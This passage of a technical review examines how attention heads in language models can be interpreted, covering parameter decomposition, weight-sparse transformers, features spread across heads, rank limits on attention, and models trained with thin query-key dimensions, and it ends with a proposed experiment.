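Parameter decomposition splits the model's own weight matrices into parts that add up to the originals, whereas the methods above train something new to imitate attention. Goodfire's *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* applies it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Each part is a rank-one matrix, and a matrix can have more parts than its rank, so the parts can represent features in superposition. A second network predicts which parts the model needs at each token. Training searches for the combinations of supposedly unneeded parts whose removal does the most damage, and adjusts the decomposition to limit that damage.

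Splitting $W_Q$ and $W_K$ this way also splits every attention score. For head $h$ and two tokens at distance $\tau$,

$$\text{score}_h(q,k)=\sum_{c,\,c'}\big(v_c^\top x_q\big)\big(w_{c'}^\top x_k\big)\,m^h_{cc'}(\tau),$$

apart from a small remainder. Each $v_c$ is the direction that one query part reads, and each $w_{c'}$ is the direction that one key part reads. All the heads in a layer share these readings and differ only in the coefficients $m^h_{cc'}$, which also include the effect of rotary position embeddings.

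In the second layer, only 15 query parts and 48 key parts were in use, giving 720 possible pairs. If those parts account for everything that matters, no head in the layer needs a QK rank above 15, although the head dimension is 128. This is the strongest sign so far that a trained head can work with far fewer directions than its dimension allows.

It comes from a small model, though, and from the layer with the fewest parts in use. The decomposition is also imperfect. Running the model with only the parts marked as needed in every layer raised its loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The search for damaging combinations caused moderate damage after 20 steps, but about 30 times as much after 160. The Goodfire researchers don't think a good decomposition should withstand every such search, because a search can also exploit random interference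 in circuits the model isn't using.

Three pairs show what the query-key parts do:

- One query part and one key part are needed on nearly every token. Their interaction is strongest at short distances, so they make heads attend to recent tokens. When the researchers removed the query part, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in all the heads that had attended there.
- The same query part also interacts with a key part for punctuation, newlines and some common words. This pair directs attention to earlier boundaries in the text, at different distances in different heads.
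- Another query part responds to linking verbs such as "is" and "seems". It interacts with a key part for "it", mostly in one head.

In the third pair, a linking verb attends to "it", even an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. The pair's best examples are phrases such as "it is", which make the rule look more specific than it is. The query part also responds strongly to linking verbs after "she" or "they", but removing it there makes no difference because no matching key is present. We therefore can't tell from the query part's response alone whether removing it would make a difference.

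The first two pairs share a query part that is almost always active. Most attention scores in this layer involve either that part or the key part paired with it in the first pair. Much of the heads' behavior is therefore a default that depends on position or on the key, similar to that of the fixed-distance heads Cheng and colleagues studied.

Unlike an SAE, this method didn't split its parts further when more were available. The number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000 while the number available varied eightfold. A count of query-key pairs from such a decomposition should therefore depend less on dictionary size than a count from QK attribution does.

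### Rank-one parts with two jobs

The Goodfire researchers also found that a rank-one part can be polysemantic. In some decompositions, a single part seemed to contribute to two unrelated computations, one when its reading was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative. The overloaded toy heads could fit two feature pairs into one direction pair in the same way.

Adding up parts can hide even more than two jobs. If eight rank-one parts read different directions but write the same one, their sum still has rank one:

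$$u v_1^\top+u v_2^\top+\dots+u v_8^\top=u\,(v_1+v_2+\dots+v_8)^\top .$$

A method that selects only for low rank and few active parts does not favor separating the eight jobs, because one part counts as active whenever any of them comes up, whether they are merged or separate. The researchers describe a theoretical model in which this merging happens, with 64 circuits sharing layers only 21 neurons wide. To discourage merging, they added a penalty that grows slightly faster than in proportion to how often the model needs a part. Parts needed less often then incur a smaller penalty per use, so separating jobs that come up in different texts lowers the total penalty.

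This is the simplest form of the superposition objection, and it applies to methods designed to find interpretable parts as much as to ordinary heads. The researchers call the rank constraint one possible proxy for simplicity and say that a general measure is still missing.

*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, August 2026) describes a method that needs less compute and makes the connections sparse. It approximates each weight matrix as a product of two sparse matrices. Each unit between these two matrices is a rank-one part that reads from only a few input coordinates and writes to only a few output coordinates. After fine-tuning the nonzero values, Yan et al. could replace all the attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small at once. In principle, one could also expand attention scores into pairs of these units.

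Their tests measure whether a small set of units preserves the model's answers on tasks such as indirect object identification. A set could pass without explaining why any head attends where it does. A unit that reads few coordinates can still be hard to name, since a feature is usually a direction that involves many coordinates of the residual stream.

### Features spread across heads

All of these methods let a unit of attention span several heads. The best evidence that this helps comes from another experiment by Jermyn and colleagues. They trained 100,000 features to reproduce what one layer of an 18-layer model does, and gave each feature its own fixed mixture of the attention patterns of that layer's heads. When they restricted each feature to a single head, they usually needed 2–4 times as many active features to reach the same error. The restricted features also attended more often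 between tokens that seemed unrelated.

A similar effect appeared across layers. An SAE trained jointly on the value vectors (what heads read from the tokens they attend to) from layers 4 and 10 needed about half as many active features as two separate SAEs to reach the same error.

He et al. measured how many original heads in Pythia-160M are needed to account for 90% of each Lorsa head's output. About half of the Lorsa heads needed only one, about a quarter needed two, and the rest needed three or more.

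Redundancy could explain much of this. If three heads in a layer all perform induction, a feature limited to one of them has to appear three times to capture the full effect, even though each head is easy to understand by itself. The Lorsa head for "you", for example, draws almost equally on heads 5.0 and 5.7, which are both induction heads.

Luger and colleagues suspect that some features really are spread across heads, but they would count an example as confirmed only if the behaviour is hard to interpret in any one head and becomes clear when several heads are viewed together. The recent-token pair in Goodfire's model doesn't clearly meet this standard, because one of the heads it affects is an ordinary previous-token head that an analyst could recognise without the others. The Goodfire researchers reserve "superposition" for layers that perform more computations than the number of heads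 they spread them over.

The definition matters when explaining a head by its rank. If the heads are redundant, an analyst can study one low-rank head and learn the rule they all follow. But if a feature only becomes clear across several heads, each head might read a single direction, and studying it alone could still mislead the analyst about what the layer is matching.

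## Models trained with narrow or sparse query-key weights

When a decomposition of a trained model is messy, it is hard to tell whether the method or the model caused this. Researchers can constrain attention during training and see whether the result is easier to explain. A group at OpenAI did this by forcing most of a model's weights to zero. Others have trained models whose heads have query and key vectors with very few dimensions.

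### A circuit that closes strings

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2-style models on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries of every weight matrix and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron and each attention channel (one coordinate of a head's query, key or value vector) could therefore read from only a few residual channels (coordinates of the residual stream).

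One of their tasks was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The model does this in two steps:

1. At the opening quote, the first MLP layer writes to two residual channels. The "quote detector" is positive for both single and double quotes. The "quote type classifier" is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones.
2. In a later layer, one head reads the quote detector into a key channel and the quote type into a value channel. The query at the last token is a positive constant, so the head attends to the opening quote and copies its type.

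The head's score on this task is a constant times one key reading, so we can explain where it attends without naming any query feature. Gao and colleagues checked this by fixing the query channel at one value across the training data, which raised the loss about 18% as much as removing the output did. The constant is therefore a good approximation, though the query carries some information elsewhere.

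In another circuit, a single query channel does vary. To detect whether a list is nested, the model averages a signal for open brackets over the text so far and writes the result to the residual stream as "list depth". A later head reads the depth into a query channel. That head also has an attention sink, which takes most of the attention unless the query is large enough. If this explanation is right, a very long list should dilute the average and make the model miss the nesting. Long lists did cause this error, both in this model and in dense models (those without the sparsity constraint) of similar ability.

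### How much smaller the circuits are

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of neurons and channels that still achieved a loss of 0.15, with everything else frozen at its average activation. They then counted the edges, the nonzero weights that connect the remaining parts, and found nine in the string-closing circuit. Averaged across tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar loss on the training data.

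However, making a model sparser at a fixed total size worsened its predictions. The sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability.

A small circuit can also leave out the attention we want to explain. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the comparison on models trained on short stories and usually found smaller circuits in the sparse ones. But in one model, a head that helps choose between "he" and "she" attended strongly to the person's name, while the same head attended evenly to every token in the pruned circuit, which had no query or key channels. The circuit still worked because its value channels were active almost only on names, so averaging over all the tokens picked up little else.

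That circuit looks simpler by edge count than one with the real attention pattern. Drori set deleted parts to zero instead of to their averages, which usually gave smaller circuits and may have made them less faithful. The constant-query test is better evidence about the string-closing head because it changes one channel and leaves the rest of the model running.

### Sparsity or low rank

The OpenAI models were narrow as well as sparse. Most had a head dimension of 16, which Gao and colleagues found "anecdotally" made heads more monosemantic. But there are three reasons to think sparsity mattered more than head size.

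The string-closing key is easy to name mainly because the residual channel it reads carries little besides information about quotes. If that channel also carried features for brackets and numbers, the key would still read only one channel, but calling the head a quote detector would be wrong.

Sparsity also makes individual channels meaningful. As described earlier, we can mix an ordinary head's query coordinates without changing its scores, so its individual channels are arbitrary. In a sparse model, almost any such mixing would replace zero weights with nonzero ones.

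The training method also kept only about a quarter of the activations nonzero, so a head with 16 channels has about four active in the query and four in the key. If the two sets were independent, a score would involve only one nonzero product on average, even in a head whose $W_{QK}$ had rank 16.

Sparse weights limit interference directly because a weight of zero can't pass on an unwanted feature. The post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* calls this the method's big advantage. But in the more complex tasks, Gao and colleagues still found concepts spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

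They also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned maps between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's quote-type channel and mapped the change to the dense model, the dense model became more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. This connects the quote-type information that the two models copy, but it doesn't show what makes the dense model's heads attend to the quote.

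### Individual weights in sparse and dense models

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether a short description could predict when a single weight matters. They set one nonzero weight to zero and found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then proposed up to 100 conditions, such as "the token is 'import' or 'from'", written as Python functions.

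To pass, a condition had to hold on no more than half of all tokens. Restoring the weight only where the condition held had to recover at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else could recover at most 25%. The researchers then retested the best condition on ten new samples of text.

| Model | Weights | Share of nonzero weights that passed reliably |
|---|---|---|
| Code model from Gao and colleagues | Sparse | 15.0% |
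| Story model from Drori | Sparse | 9.6% |
| Story model from Drori | Dense | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M | Dense | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between the two story models, which have the same architecture, and it shows a sixfold difference. Most weights failed even in the sparse models, partly because the conditions could refer only to nearby tokens, not to meaning. One weight in the string-closing circuit scored −0.98 (where 1 is perfect) when the condition could use only the current token, and 0.83 when it could also use up to eight previous tokens.

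All the weights in these samples came from MLP layers, so we don't know the corresponding figures for query and key weights. The study also compares sparse models with dense ones and doesn't compare heads of different widths.

### What narrow heads cannot compute

Narrowing the heads of a dense model may stop it from making some comparisons at all. Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna (2025), in *Quality over Quantity in Attention Layers*, the published version of *On the Benefits of Rank in Attention Layers*, give the precise conditions for their nearest-neighbour result. An attention layer receives a query vector and two candidate vectors in $d$ dimensions and has to output the candidate closer to the query. The query is a random unit vector, and the candidates are a random pair of unit vectors at right angles. With $H$ heads of rank $r$, the average squared error is at least $\epsilon$ in either of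 these cases:

$$\text{High accuracy:}\quad r\le d-3,\quad \epsilon\le\frac{c}{d+1},\quad H\le C\cdot 2^{\,d-(r+1)\log_2(2d/r)}$$

$$\text{High dimension:}\quad d\ge 5,\quad \epsilon\ge\frac{c'}{d-2e^2r},\quad H\le\frac12\left(\frac{1}{2e}\cdot\frac{d}{r+C'/\epsilon}\right)^{C'/\epsilon}$$

The constants $c$, $c'$, $C$ and $C'$ don't depend on the size of the layer. For $d=64$, the exponent in the high-accuracy case is 50 at rank 1, 28 at rank 8 and 13 at rank 16. At rank 32 it is −2, so the bound no longer rules anything out.

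The theorem allows each head to set its attention by any function of the full query and $r$ readings from each candidate, so rotary embeddings would not avoid the limit. But it covers only one attention layer and inputs spread evenly in all directions, whereas the features of text may need comparing along only a few directions.

It also doesn't prove that low-rank heads fail no matter how many are used, since enough of them can succeed with two candidates. For long inputs, Amsel and colleagues conjecture that no low-rank transformer of fixed size can handle every number of candidates, however many layers it has.

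Their experiments are consistent with this. They trained transformers to find the farthest of 16 points in 64 dimensions. In a one-layer model, a single full-rank head learned the task, while 128 heads of rank 32 did not. Adding layers helped, but low-rank models still performed much worse than full-rank ones. The 2024 version also reports that low-rank accuracy fell as the number of points grew.

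In the one-layer full-rank models, the learned $W_{QK}$ was almost exactly a negative multiple of the identity matrix. This is another example of a short rule at full rank, in which the head attends to whatever is least like the query.

### Language models with thin keys

Language modelling seems to need fewer dimensions than this geometric task. In *Thin Keys, Full Values*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) shortened the query and key vectors but kept the value vectors at full size, mainly to save memory. The table gives the perplexity they measured (the exponential of the average prediction loss, where lower is better), with the query-key dimensions per head in brackets.

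| Model size | Full | Half | Quarter | Eighth | Sixteenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million parameters | 35.67 (32) | 36.42 (16) | 37.22 (8) | 38.38 (4) | – |
| 125 million | 22.80 (64) | – | 23.77 (16) | 24.45 (8) | 25.30 (4) |
| 7 billion | 9.3 (128) | – | 9.2 (32) | – | – |

In the two smaller models, cutting the dimensions to a quarter raised perplexity by 4.3%. The 7-billion-parameter model did no worse with the cut, but it trained on only about three tokens per parameter, and the researchers warn that a modest penalty may appear with more training.

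They even trained a small language model with one query-key dimension per head, so that every head had rank one. Its test perplexity was only 3.5% worse than the full-size model's. That gap probably understates how much the low rank hurts performance, because the full-size model badly overfit its small training set, and a narrower model has less capacity to overfit.

Yao and colleagues also compressed the keys of the trained GPT-2, which is a different test from training with narrow heads. They approximated each layer's whole key matrix, reducing its rank from 768 to as low as 128. Even at rank 192, or "16 per head", a head could use 64 dimensions, as long as all the heads drew them from the same 192-dimensional space. The result is therefore evidence about overlap between heads, not about the rank of any single head.

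### Where the lost dimensions go

A model with narrow heads can make up for lost rank by combining several heads. Suppose the query should match $(1,1)$ among four keys, $(1,1)$, $(1,-1)$, $(-1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$. A rank-two head can score them 4, 0, 0 and −4, which puts 96% of its attention on the right key. A rank-one head that reads only the first coordinate has to split its attention between $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, and one that reads only the second has to split it between $(1,1)$ and $(-1,1)$. Averaged over these two heads, the right key gets half the attention and each partial match gets a quarter.

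Each rank-one head is easier to describe than the rank-two head. But neither rank-one head singles out $(1,1)$, so a later layer has to identify the key that both attend to. To explain the final choice, we would have to explain that layer too.

In one of the thin-key experiments, Yao and colleagues trained a two-layer model with four heads per layer to copy the token eight positions back, and it reached 100% accuracy with one query-key dimension per head. They conclude that selecting by position needs only one dimension per head. Yet no head could have put the most attention on the right token every time. A rank-one head ranks the tokens in one order or its reverse, so among any three neighbouring queries, at least two share an order. The right tokens for those two queries are different, and both tokens are visible to both queries, so the head can't rank the right token first for both. Here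 too, the model must recover the answer from heads that don't always single out the right token.

In a task that required looking up a symbol among eight random pairs, one query-key dimension per head gave 65% accuracy and two gave 100%. Two dimensions let the 16 possible symbols point in different directions around a circle, but neither coordinate then represents a single symbol.

Depth can also replace rank, but it makes the model much harder to interpret. Amsel and colleagues proved that two layers of rank-one heads can solve the nearest-neighbour task with two candidates, using on the order of $d^3/\epsilon^2$ heads and extra position labels. Each first-layer head reads random directions and selects the right candidate slightly more often than chance, and the second layer takes a majority vote. In 64 dimensions, a head that reads the same random direction for both the query and the key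 would be right about 53% of the time. An analyst could describe every first-layer head exactly and still have almost no idea why the model selected one candidate.

Adler also proved a general lower limit behind the trend reported earlier. To store $m'$ relations among $m$ items, a layer needs a total key dimension that grows at least as fast as

$$\frac{m'}{d_{\text{model}}}\log\frac{m^2}{m'} .$$

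A layer already at this limit would need twice as many heads if we halved the head dimension.

Models predict best with heads of intermediate width. *SAS* (2025) reports perplexities for models 768 dimensions wide with 1 to 96 heads. Perplexity fell from 6.08 with one head to 5.82 with 12 heads of 64 dimensions, then rose as the heads became narrower.

### The missing experiment

The most direct way to run the test suggested earlier, comparing feature-pair counts across heads of different rank, would be to train language models with different head dimensions. No published study appears to have made this comparison. Gao and colleagues tried several head dimensions but describe the benefit for monosemanticity only as anecdotal. Yao and colleagues measured performance. *The Dual-Stream Transformer* (2026) reports that in models of fixed width with different numbers of heads, attention became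 more focused as heads became more specialised. But a mixture of features can make a head attend sharply to one token.

A proper comparison could go like this:

1. Train models with head dimensions of, say, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 until they reach the same loss. In one series, keep the number of heads fixed. In another, add heads so that the total query-key dimension stays fixed.
2. Train sparse autoencoders on the residual streams with the same method, dictionary size and number of active features. Report how much of each attention score falls into the error terms.
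3. On the same texts, count the feature pairs needed for 90% of the score difference, as in the earlier proposal, using the average of the alternatives for comparison.
4. Add up the counts over all the heads that a given behaviour depends on.
5. Remove the named features and check whether attention shifts as predicted.

Comparing models at equal loss matters because a narrower model may be easier to explain only because it does less. The comparison also needs the total number of pairs across all heads, since 48 heads with ten pairs each are no simpler than 12 heads with 40 pairs each, unless many of the pairs repeat.

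The experiment would also need a control with random directions. Each cell of the feature-pair table is a single product of two readings at rank one, but a sum of many products at high rank, which evens out the sizes. A few large cells could dominate a rank-one table even if the head's directions were unrelated to the model's features. The count should fall by more than it does with random directions before we credit narrow heads with reading cleaner features.

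Repeating the experiment with sparse weights would separate the effects of sparse weights and narrow heads, which the OpenAI models combined. If the counts fell with sparser weights at every head dimension but barely changed with narrower heads, sparsity would be the main reason the string-closing key has a clear meaning.
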